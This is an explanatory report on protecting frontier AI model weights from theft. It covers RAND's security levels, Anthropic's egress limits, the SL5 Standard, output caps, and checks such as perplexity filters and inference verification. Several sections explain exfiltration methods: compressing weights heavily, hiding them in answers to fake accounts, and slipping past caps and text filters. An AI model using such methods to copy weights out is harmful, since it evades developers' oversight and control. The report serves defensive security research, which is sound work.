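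RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and 12 from government security or the security industry. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Their views ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every kind of attacker to thinking that no system could ever seriously hinder the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to seriously harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

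Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it cuts the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND thought better interfaces could ease this conflict considerably. Its SL3 limits are a compromise that lets 20 people make copies and up to 100 run their own code behind a cap.

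The experts also had a "heated debate" about output caps. Some called them an incredibly useful way to prevent theft that need not interfere much with legitimate work. Others said caps don't work and would also severely harm legitimate use. RAND didn't report how many experts took each side, or any measurements that could settle the question.

Some of this disagreement may come from people imagining different uses. A cap hardly affects a researcher who wants a few statistics, but it could be very disruptive for one who needs to move large sets of activations to another machine. A company has a different problem, because it has to fit all its customers' answers under the cap.

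The online essay *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues for trying caps on customer services anyway. It suggests that a strict enough limit on uploads from a company's inference servers might prevent theft of the weights, even by an attacker with complete control of those servers, while still letting the company serve its customers. Such limits are also relatively simple to enforce. If a limit that strict proved impractical, a looser one could still make theft harder by forcing the thief to use a substantial fraction of the servers' upload capacity.

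## What have later standards and AI companies adopted?

In May 2025 Anthropic began limiting the flow of data out of the systems that hold Claude's weights. It announced the limits with Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. These levels come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. They are separate from RAND's similarly named SL1 to SL5.

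Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needs ASL-3 security if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model crossed the weapons threshold.

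### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described a programme of more than 100 new security controls. Many followed established practice elsewhere, but Anthropic called its "egress bandwidth controls" more unusual and experimental. They restrict how fast data can leave the environments where Anthropic keeps the weights. If someone starts copying a very large file, the traffic stands out, and security systems can block it. Anthropic described the controls as preliminary, but expected the limits to become low enough over time that even a thief who had broken into much of its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed.

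Setting the limits had already been useful because it forced Anthropic to find out how data were leaving its systems. The company also saw the limits as preparation for keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually become necessary.

A limit can be much looser if it only has to hold until someone notices the theft than if it is the only defense. Suppose a thief needs 100 GB. If the security team always notices within a week, a limit of 14 GB per day is just low enough. RAND's suggested SL4 cap for a 1 TB model is about a hundred times lower and would delay the same thief for two years. The looser limit fails if a thief goes unnoticed for eight days.

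It is unclear how strict Anthropic's limits are. Neither the activation report nor the risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 gives a rate. Readers also can't tell whether answers to customers count towards the limit, whether each data centre has its own allowance, or whether dedicated hardware enforces the limit. Anthropic (2026) explains in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of its main safety goals, that it redacts the public version partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections. Secrecy makes sense for an alarm, since a thief who knew the threshold could stay just below it. It matters much less for a strict cap, because a thief who knew the cap still couldn't copy the weights any faster.

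In the February risk report, Anthropic claimed less for the controls than it had hoped for in May 2025, writing that they made the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights "more time-consuming and detectable". It also listed technical controls that stop anyone from writing the weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. Without these, a thief might copy the file to another storage account at the same cloud provider, and the data might never cross the limited connection.

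Anthropic's published measures for its own staff mostly control who can reach the weights. An employee who needs them must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A restricted interface would also limit what the employee can do once they have access. On a web page about changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists such an interface among the ASL-3 plans it drew up in October 2024, saying researchers would get "user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights". Anthropic called these plans non-binding, and the tools aren't among the main new measures in the activation report.

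### Which attackers ASL-3 covers

ASL-3 security aims to make Anthropic "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights. It covers criminal gangs, terrorist groups, activist hackers, corporate spies, and state hackers who use broad techniques without singling out Anthropic. It excludes state operations aimed specifically at the company and about ten other groups with state-level resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have ongoing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

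Anthropic extended the exclusion to all such insiders on May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. Until then, according to Anthropic's list of changes, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The broader exclusion makes ASL-3 narrower than RAND's SL3, which covers an employee with real access to the weights. Such employees are the main reason for restricted interfaces. The egress limits may still slow a dishonest employee down, but Anthropic doesn't promise that they will.

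Anthropic has changed its explanation for the exclusions. In 2025 it left out the most capable outside attackers because it expected further tests to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. In February 2026 it wrote that stopping states and sophisticated insiders would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

Anthropic also rewrote its policy that month. It kept the broad aims of ASL-3 but dropped the lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, is organised around roadmaps and risk reports. In its roadmap, Anthropic promises protections at least as rigorous as those it had in February 2026, but says the specific tools may change. It could therefore replace the egress limits with something equally strong without breaking its promise.

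The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on the company's August 2026 risk report to describe how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, and if they had, Anthropic couldn't have cut them off. The incident doesn't test the egress limits because there is no sign that the contractors tried to copy the weights.

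A thief could also get more from the weights than most customers can get from the service. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only and Fable 5 more widely, but the two have identical weights, according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Fable 5 has broader filters around it, so someone who stole its weights would have Mythos 5 without any filters.

### Copies in other companies' data centres

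Anthropic runs Claude on other companies' machines as well as its own. In February 2026 it listed Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services among the places where customers could use Claude Opus 4.6. In late 2025 a critic had argued publicly that this arrangement probably violated Anthropic's own policy.

The critic started from Anthropic's promise to protect against corporate espionage teams. A cloud company might have such a team, which could reach the servers that run Claude if a senior executive supported it. Someone with unlimited physical access to a server can probably read the weights out of its memory. The critic thought there was only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider this theft worth attempting within a year. But Anthropic's policy covered corporate espionage teams whether or not they had a strong motive.

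An egress limit would do nothing against this attack, because data taken directly from the hardware don't pass through the limited connection.

A security executive at Anthropic replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments. A commenter in the same discussion argued that being near a server doesn't give someone access to the data on it. Amazon, for example, designed its Nitro system so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and outside reviewers found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections.

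Another Anthropic employee first replied that the policy didn't cover the critic's scenario, because it excluded sophisticated insiders. The critic objected that hardly anyone would call an executive at Google an insider at Anthropic. The employee then said they had understood the exclusion to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and that they weren't sure why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights". On this reading, the policy does cover data-centre staff who can touch the machines but have no permission to use the weights. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against such staff, but wasn't personally confident about how hard it would be for them to steal the weights.

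The critic was right that the wording was unclear. In its February 2026 risk report, published after this exchange, Anthropic used the same definition of a sophisticated insider and still listed corporate spies among the attackers it protects against.

The theft's chances of success are harder to judge. A review of Amazon's access controls doesn't show what a skilled team could do with a server and plenty of time, and Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design for. But it may also be difficult for a team to reach the right server unnoticed. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent security, including access approval, audit logs and protection against insiders. Its published examples don't include egress limits, though the list isn't exhaustive. The executive declined to discuss particular partners.

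### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has designed a much stricter system. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, written as additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. This draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to do so.

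Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former security head at Google DeepMind for their contributions, but say these people don't necessarily endorse everything in the document.

The design has an outer network, the SL5 Network, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can link several data centres and offices if each building meets the security requirements and the links between them are encrypted. The weight enclaves sit inside this network and hold the most sensitive models, along with the systems for training, inference, fine-tuning and research into how the models work internally.

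Thiergart and colleagues set four main rules for an enclave:

- It may run only code that the organisation has tested and cryptographically signed.
- It must fit within a single facility.
- It may not connect directly to another enclave over a network.
- Hardware must limit how fast data can flow out of it.

A researcher would normally work on the outer network and send requests to the enclave. AI systems could also plan experiments inside the enclave and have them carried out in confined areas of the outer network.

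The SL5 Standard is stricter than RAND's alternatives A and B for SL3 because it requires both approved code and a cap. Approval might not stop someone from combining several harmless-looking operations to get data out, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

The SL5 Network is meant mainly for a company whose models are close to automating AI research. Its designers expect the value of such models to come increasingly from research inside the company and less from selling access. This makes the cap much easier to work within, since the network has no public services and so doesn't need to send answers to customers. But a company couldn't sell online access to a model while keeping every copy of it on such a network. RAND's SL5 proposal had its sealed devices for that purpose.

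### A cap without a number

The output cap appears under control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration". NIST's general version requires an organisation to prevent data from leaking out and to test its defenses regularly. Thiergart and colleagues add a hardware limit on output, which should stop a theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected", along with monitoring and tests for hidden data. The approach Anthropic described in 2025, by contrast, relied on someone noticing the theft.

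Thiergart and colleagues leave the level of the cap to each organisation, which should base it on the size of the model and the attackers it expects, so that stealing the weights would take an attacker unacceptably long. They state that this assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave, and that the organisation needs other protections if it isn't.

The assumption is incomplete without a period of time, because a model's outputs keep adding up while its size stays fixed. An enclave that releases 3 GB per day will release more than 1 TB within a year. To tell whether the assumption holds, an organisation therefore has to decide how many months or years a theft should take. It should also compare the outputs with the effective size of the weights, as RAND advised.

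Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing what leaves the enclave by moving systems that handle a lot of data inside, sending out summaries instead of full results, or removing the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer (invented figures), sending only the answer reduces the output by a factor of 41. Any software that checks the reasoning for signs of trouble would then have to run inside the enclave.

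Transfers that exceed the cap have to use encrypted physical media. This would make it much harder to train one model across several sites, and also creates a route the cap doesn't protect. RAND wanted any disc leaving its SL5 network to hold at most 1% of the weights, but a disc used to move a model between enclaves has to hold all of them. Security then depends on the encryption, the people who control the keys and the people who carry the disc.

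### Anthropic's experiments with isolation

Anthropic has been testing how an isolated network would affect its work. *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier versions of Anthropic's roadmap, shows that in February 2026 the company was considering a very small "mock secure research environment" with simulated isolated networks and limited remote connections. By April it had started the project and planned to finish a list of the necessary components, with cost and timeline estimates, by May 15.

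In May, Anthropic moved the deadline to the end of September so that it could work on more general security improvements first. It wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might already exist.

In October Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test how much productivity would be lost. It gave no measurements of the loss and had not focused on the physical security the environments would need. It planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future" and had begun to introduce some of the other controls it had identified.

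The October plan doesn't necessarily contradict the doubts from May. Inference needs only a narrow interface, while research involves many kinds of request, so a company could isolate inference long before research. Anthropic hasn't committed to isolating its research.

The October update also added physical security at data centres to a group of improvements due by July 2027, because Anthropic is expanding its own data centres. Anthropic could rely less on other companies' staff if it ran more of its models there, but it would then have to guard against its own staff and contractors at those sites.

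RAND's figures remain the only numerical caps among the documents compared here:

| Document | Date | Restricted interface or output cap | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* | 2024 | Both | 1% of the weights per year for staff running their own code at SL3; 5% per year at SL4; 50 GB per month at SL5 | Voluntary recommendations |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 plans | October 2024 | Research tools without direct access to weights | None | Non-binding plan |
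| Anthropic's activation report | May 2025 | Egress limits, described as preliminary | None published | Voluntary; part of how the company meets its own policy |
| Anthropic's risk report | February 2026 | Egress limits | None published | Voluntary; describes existing controls |
| SL5 Standard, version 0.1 (Thiergart and colleagues) | March 2026 | Both, with the cap enforced by hardware | Left to each organisation | Voluntary draft |
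| Anthropic's roadmap | October 2026 | Isolated environments for inference | None published | Voluntary plan that the company may change |

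## How slow must the way out be, and can a busy service live with that?

Anyone can work out how long an output cap would delay a thief with one division:

time to copy the weights = effective size ÷ rate at which the thief can send data

The effective size is the smallest amount of data from which the thief could rebuild a useful model. The rate can't exceed the cap, and it will be lower if the thief has to leave room for customers' answers so that nobody notices. A company that wants protection even against an unnoticed theft should assume the thief can use the whole cap.

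### How far a thief can shrink the file

Lossless compression, as in a zip file, doesn't help a thief much. Models often store each weight in 16 bits, with eight for the exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and eight for the sign and remaining digits. *Unweight* (Nikulin, 2026), a technical report from the internet company Cloudflare, reports that the exponent carries about 2.6 bits of information and that the other eight bits are nearly incompressible. A perfect copy therefore still needs about 10.6 of the 16 bits.

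But a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. A 4 TB file of 16-bit weights would shrink to 250 GB if the thief used both of RAND's shortcuts: rounding every weight to 4 bits and taking only a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model.

A thief can go further by taking a damaged copy and repairing it later. Companies compress models to run them cheaply, so the compressed model has to work straight away. A thief can afford to retrain the model on a modest amount of text first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested this on two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They scored the repaired models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%:

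| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

Retraining the smaller model took one billion tokens, about 0.01% of what Alibaba had used to train it. Applying the same retraining to random weights produced a score of 25.6, so the useful knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

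Brown and colleagues summarise their results as 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs", but their exam scores don't support a claim that strong. The smaller model lost little at 14-fold compression but eight points at 28-fold. The larger one lost 22 points at 11-fold, though it got only a twentieth as much retraining. They also compressed the weights of Llama-3-70B, a much bigger model, 160-fold with little numerical error, but lacked the resources to test fully whether that copy still worked. Even so, a state could afford far more retraining than an academic team, and larger models generally showed less error at the same compression.

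Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered another shortcut in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. The thief could use the company's own servers to train a smaller model that imitates the big one, then steal the small model. This would be hard to hide because it would occupy many of the company's chips for a while, and Greenblatt doubted it would be easier than training a model elsewhere.

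### How much compression speeds up a theft

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take. In their scenario, a thief has taken over the servers of a public AI service and hides pieces of the weights in answers to fake accounts. The model has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, or 3.6 TB. The thief controls up to 200,000 of the service's 100 million daily users, and a tenth of the data in each answer can carry hidden material. At the top of those ranges, the times work out as follows:

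| What each user receives per day | Data per user | Time to send the full file | Time after 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 KB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 30 MB | 6 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Compression cuts the time "from months to days", as the paper's abstract puts it, only if the service also sends out images. With text alone, the theft still takes half a year even with compression, but the thief is using only 0.02% of the text the service sends out.

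A faster theft also gives the company fewer days to catch the thief. If the chance of detection is *p* per day, a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With *p* at 0.1%, as Brown and colleagues assumed, compression raises the thief's chance of success against the text-only service from 0.2% to 83%. If the company could raise *p* to 1%, the chance after compression would fall to 15%, so better monitoring could matter as much as a lower cap. The formula leaves out the possibility that a busier thief is easier to catch.

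Brown and colleagues tried three ways of changing the weights to hinder a thief. The first was to fine-tune a model so that its weights compress less well, but this made compression only 3–10% harder. The second, which Greenblatt had also suggested, was to rearrange the weights regularly without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. They found that a thief could easily undo much of the rearrangement.

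They preferred the third defense, a hidden watermark in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. It takes a tenth of a second to add and survived ordinary fine-tuning, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark could help a company find out how a theft happened and take the thief to court. But it can't delay the theft, and a foreign intelligence service may not care much about being identified.

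### A cap for a model with two trillion parameters

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters takes up 1 TB. With RAND's tenfold discount, its effective size is 100 GB. If the company wants a theft to take five years, the cap is:

100 GB ÷ (5 × 365 days) ≈ 55 MB per day

This is about 5,100 bits per second, or 20 GB a year. That is 2% of the file, between RAND's suggested caps of 1% and 5%.

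The tenfold discount is fairly cautious, since it amounts to 0.4 bits per weight, less than in any copy that Brown and colleagues tested on the exam. But if a thief could shrink a large model to 0.1 bits per weight, as the untested Llama result hints, the effective size would be 25 GB and the cap would hold for only 15 months. For a looser cap of 1 GB per day, Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, calculated that 2 TB of weights would take 2,000 days to leave, and noted that compression could shorten this. With the tenfold discount, it would take 200 days.

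The same cap wouldn't protect a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that companies often train to customize a model. An adapter might be 100 MB, which would leak in two days.

At two bytes per token, 55 MB per day is enough for 27 million tokens of text. By Brown and colleagues' file-size figures, it is also enough for 37 images, 57 minutes of voice or 88 seconds of video.

### The case that a service's output is small

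Greenblatt's 2024 case for strict caps on customer services compares the number of tokens a model writes with its number of parameters, both of which depend on how companies spend their money. If a company expected its best model to process far more tokens in use than it saw in training, it would usually do better to spend more on training. Greenblatt therefore guessed that lifetime use would exceed the training data by at most a factor of 10 to 100, and that the factor might well be smaller. Chinchilla scaling, a common rule of thumb, calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. Most tokens processed in use are ones the model reads, which don't have to leave the enclave. Greenblatt concluded that a model might write about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters.

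That conclusion depends on favourable assumptions. If the model generates as many tokens as it was trained on, it generates 20 per parameter. At the top of Greenblatt's range, it would generate 2,000 per parameter. Greenblatt called this ratio the main source of uncertainty and excluded cheaper models, which companies train for very heavy use.

Greenblatt imagined a future GPT-6 whose weights would take up 100 TB even after compression, and which would write a short book for every person on earth. Eight billion books of 100,000 tokens each make 800 trillion tokens. If the company could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

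Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that caps could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that the caps would at least be a useful line of defense.

### What services send out in 2026

One objection is that large services already send out far too much text. In February 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was generating about 100 billion words per day, or roughly 270 GB at two bytes per token. Greenblatt replied that perhaps a tenth of this came from GPT-4, the model most worth protecting.

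By 2026 the estimates were higher. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg (2026) guessed that OpenAI was producing about 1 TB of text per day and that a frontier model took up about 1 TB, so a cap would delay a thief by only a day. Rinberg miscalculated the size of one trillion tokens, which at two bytes each take up 2 TB, not 500 GB. Correcting this raises the estimate to 4 TB per day. Rinberg also assumed that half of all tokens were output, but thought the real share was probably lower. If it is 10%, a figure that a commenter on the post took from data on other services, the corrected estimate falls to 0.8 TB per day.

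Google's figures are more recent. Its APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens per minute in October 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That is 46 trillion per day. If 10% is output, Google's models generate 4.6 trillion tokens per day for API customers alone, or about 9 TB. At that rate they would fill Greenblatt's eight billion books in less than six months. Thompson (2026), in *Output per frontier AI model*, quotes a December 2025 estimate that a single AI company might generate around 10 trillion tokens per day, or 20 TB.

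These totals cover many models, but a thief needs the weights of only one. *Gemini 4 Neon Passes 100 Trillion Tokens in Two Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) gives a figure for one model, Google's mid-tier Gemini 4 Neon, launched in November. At the same 10% share, Neon generates about 0.7 trillion tokens (1.4 TB) per day for API customers.

Greenblatt's estimate for total output was roughly right for a large service, but models are much smaller than Greenblatt supposed. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 TB. Elon Musk has said that xAI's Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 will have 6 trillion, which would take up 3 TB at 4 bits per parameter. Greenblatt's imagined GPT-6 was more than thirty times larger.

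Images, voice and video make the comparison worse. One 1.5 MB image contains as much data as 750,000 tokens of text. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce the images or sound, so that only the language model's output crosses the capped connection. This doesn't help when the model that needs protecting makes the images itself. For that case, Karvonen suggests using weak models to compress and decompress images and audio.

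Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, mostly read, but they also write a lot. Rinberg estimated that about 20 colleagues in AI safety research, who used agents and API calls, together received 5 GB of output per week and sent in about twenty times as much. That is 36 MB of output per person per day, so two of these people would together exceed the 55 MB cap.

### Making the output smaller

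Greenblatt's main proposal was to compress the text before it leaves, with the help of a second, weaker model that the company wouldn't mind losing. The company keeps one copy of the weak model inside the enclave and one outside:

1. A server outside the enclave receives the customer's question and passes it in.
2. The strong model writes an answer.
3. The weak model inside predicts each token of the answer in turn, and a program records only the information needed to correct its predictions.
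4. The weak model outside makes the same predictions, and a second program uses the corrections to rebuild the answer and sends it to the customer.

The technique, called arithmetic coding, uses −log₂ *q* bits for a token to which the weak model gave probability *q*. If the weak model gave the right token a probability of 90%, the token takes 0.15 bits, and if it gave the token a probability of one in a thousand, the token takes 10 bits. The better the weak model imitates the strong one, the less data the company has to send.

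Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested this compression on real chatbot conversations. The method is lossless, so customers get exactly the answer the strong model wrote. A small open model compressed the text to 18% of its original size, and to 9%, or about 1.4 bits per token, when adapted to particular topics such as code or creative writing. That is still more than ten times the 0.1 bits per token Greenblatt hoped for. An earlier experiment by Fabien Roger, which Greenblatt reported, got below one bit per token when one small model imitated another, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. Greenblatt suggested training the strong model to write more predictably.

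Arithmetic coding also requires the weak model to produce exactly the same probabilities when encoding and decoding, but the same model can give slightly different results on different chips or when it handles different numbers of requests at once. Even a small mismatch can garble the rest of the answer.

A company could reduce the data it sends out further by changing the answers themselves. Rinberg and colleagues asked a strong model to rewrite its solutions to mathematics and programming problems as briefly as possible, then compressed the results to 3–4% of the original size. They confirmed that picking the most compressible versions didn't make the answers less accurate, but they didn't test whether people found them as clear or useful.

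Their most extreme method sends only ten bits per answer. A weak model (Claude Haiku) drafts a solution and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, a strong model (Claude Opus) answers them, and the weak model revises its draft. The questions don't need to cross the boundary, because the strong model's side can generate the same ones by running its own copy of the weak model.

On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku couldn't, this fixed 23–72% of the answers on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. But most of the gain seems to come from checking the work, with or without Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on most of the tests, and better on two. On a test of Python programming, for example, Haiku fixed 36% of the failures alone and 38% with answers from Opus. Opus was also given the correct solutions before answering. These results are therefore weak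 evidence that ten bits can carry much of a strong model's knowledge, and Rinberg says the method isn't ready for real use.

The SL5 Standard suggests keeping the model's reasoning inside the enclave. The company can also have the model write several answers and send out only the best. Greenblatt suggested storing all the unsent text and having another AI check it.

Finally, the company can give each data centre its own cap. A thief who breaks into one of ten sites then gets only a tenth of the total allowance, but one who breaks into all ten can take a different part of the weights from each and combine them.

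The next table applies these measures to Gemini 4 Neon's text output. The 100 GB is the effective size from the earlier example, not an estimate for Neon. The share of reasoning and the number of sites are invented.

| Measure, added to those above it | Data out per day | Time to send 100 GB using all of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 TB | 1.7 hours |
| Compress the text to a tenth | 140 GB | 17 hours |
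| Keep reasoning inside (three-quarters of the output) | 36 GB | 3 days |
| Spread the service over ten sites | 3.6 GB per site | 28 days |
| For comparison: the five-year cap | 55 MB | 5 years |

Even with all three measures, each site sends out 65 times as much as the five-year cap allows, not counting images, video or use through Google's own apps. If output keeps growing as fast as Google's API traffic has, the delay will shrink by a factor of more than four each year unless the models grow too.

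### Handling bursts

People don't use a service evenly through the day. Suppose traffic peaks at three times its average (an invented figure). A simple speed limit would have to allow for the peak, so much of the connection would be idle at quieter times. A thief could fill the idle capacity and send twice as much as all the customers together without slowing any answers.

Rinberg suggests a token bucket, a standard method for limiting traffic in computer networks. The "tokens" are permits to send data and have nothing to do with a language model's tokens. Permits drip into the bucket at a fixed rate until it is full, and sending a byte uses one up. When the bucket is empty, data have to wait. If the bucket holds *B* bytes and fills at *r* bytes per day, the most that can leave in *t* days is:

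*B* + *r* × *t*

The first term covers bursts and the second sets the long-run limit. With a steady limit of 55 MB per day, a 1 MB report would take 26 minutes to leave. If the bucket held a full day's allowance, the report could leave immediately, and a thief would gain only an extra 55 MB over five years. If it held a month's allowance, the extra would still be less than 2% of the 100 GB.

A bucket doesn't help with growth, however. Google's API traffic rose 40% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Rijo. A company growing that fast has to leave a lot of spare room under its cap or keep raising it. A thief can use the spare room, and might also be able to tamper with the process for raising the cap.

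A commenter on Rinberg's post objected that someone would surely notice if a thief used the entire connection and every request to OpenAI failed for a day. Rinberg agreed that this scenario was unlikely and said the theft takes proportionally longer when the thief can use less of the cap, so a thief limited to 10% needs ten times as long. The thief could also hide data in real answers, as in Brown and colleagues' scenario, and how much gets through then depends on how well the company checks those answers.

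### Where a strict cap is workable

Storage is the easiest case. A backup copy that nobody runs doesn't need to send out any data until someone restores it, so its cap can be close to zero. The company still needs a separate, well-guarded way to move the whole file.

A strict cap also suits researchers who only read results. At Nevo's figure of 100 bits per second for reading speed, 55 MB per day would be enough for more than 200 people working full-time.

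A company that uses a model internally can live with a strict cap if the model's agents also run behind it. Even with tenfold compression, 55 MB per day would cover only about 15 people who use agents as heavily as Rinberg's colleagues. Greenblatt proposed putting approved researchers' servers in an intermediate data centre next to the one with the weights. The connection between the two data centres could be fairly fast, with a much stricter cap on data leaving for the outside world. Agents could write and test code in the intermediate data centre and send out only the finished product.

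A small group of outside customers could also fit under the cap. With tenfold compression, the cap would let about 40,000 people each receive ten pages of text per day. This might suit a dangerous model that a company offers to only a few organisations. Google, for example, at first restricted Gemini 4 Carbon to trusted cyber defenders. But if those customers run agents on their own computers, they could reach the cap as quickly as Rinberg's colleagues would.

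A mass-market service can't meet a five-year cap with a model of this size, so its cap can only slow a thief down. Rinberg thinks this is still worthwhile. Without a cap, a thief who controls 10,000 servers could send a ten-thousandth of the weights from each and finish before anyone reacts. A cap could stretch the theft to days or weeks, which might give the security team time to find it and cut the connection. The team also has to be willing to cut the connection in response to an alarm, even though that would take paying customers offline.

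## Can a model's ordinary answers be checked for hidden data?

Whoever controls the server that writes an AI service's answers can hide data in them, and needs only accomplices with ordinary accounts to collect them. A cap on outgoing data that is high enough to serve a large service's customers therefore also lets a patient thief take the weights. The most promising checks run the model a second time to work out independently what it should have answered, an approach that resembles Lampson's remedy for bills that might hide data.

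### Checking whether the text looks natural

The simplest check uses only the text. In 2024 Karvonen suggested running everything that leaves the data centre through a small language model and measuring the text's perplexity, or how poorly the model predicts it. If the model gave every token a one-in-eight chance, the perplexity would be 8. Weights written out as text would look like gibberish and have a far higher perplexity.

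The filter would be cheap to run, and it could check answers after they had been sent, so customers wouldn't have to wait. It could also make many mistakes, because the company could safely let through a small amount of flagged text each day, such as 100 MB.

But the filter stops only a careless thief. A model could answer most questions in a huge number of equally natural ways, and its choice among them can carry information. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in 2002 that, if ordinary cryptography is secure, someone can hide a message so well that no practical test of the text will find it. A better check requires knowing which of the natural answers the model should have given.

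### Running the model again

Inference verification, which researchers proposed in November 2025, relies on the fact that a model's choices are less random than they look. A program picks each token with the help of random numbers, but it generates those numbers from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the model, the question and the seed can generate the same numbers and should get the same answer. In the most common method, the program adds a random number to every token's logit and picks the highest total:

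total for a token = logit + temperature × random number

The temperature is a setting that controls how much the random numbers matter. Verification then works as follows:

1. A gateway between the inference server and the customers records every question, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and the software.
2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random.
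3. It runs a trusted copy of the model on the question and the answer together, and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
4. It scores each token in the recorded answer by how likely an honest server would have been to produce it.
5. It flags the tokens with poor scores, and the security team investigates if the flags add up.

In step 3, the server always continues from the tokens the customer received, so one mismatch doesn't spoil the comparison for the rest of the answer. This is also faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts it at three to five times the speed.

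### Why honest servers disagree

Honest servers can give different answers to the same prompt, so a mismatch doesn't by itself prove that something is wrong. Computers round their results after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling at once. These small differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and gave 80 different answers.

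In their tests, more than 98% of tokens still matched exactly. When the servers produced different tokens, the choice was usually between only two or three candidates. They therefore score a token by how far its total falls below the highest total. Rounding could easily cause a small gap, but a large one needs another explanation.

A company sets the threshold for a suspicious gap by running the model on servers it trusts and recording the gaps that occur there. A stricter threshold lets a thief hide less data but flags more honest tokens. Mixing different chips requires a looser threshold. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from two types of Nvidia chip, the smallest fault they tested, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, became harder to detect.

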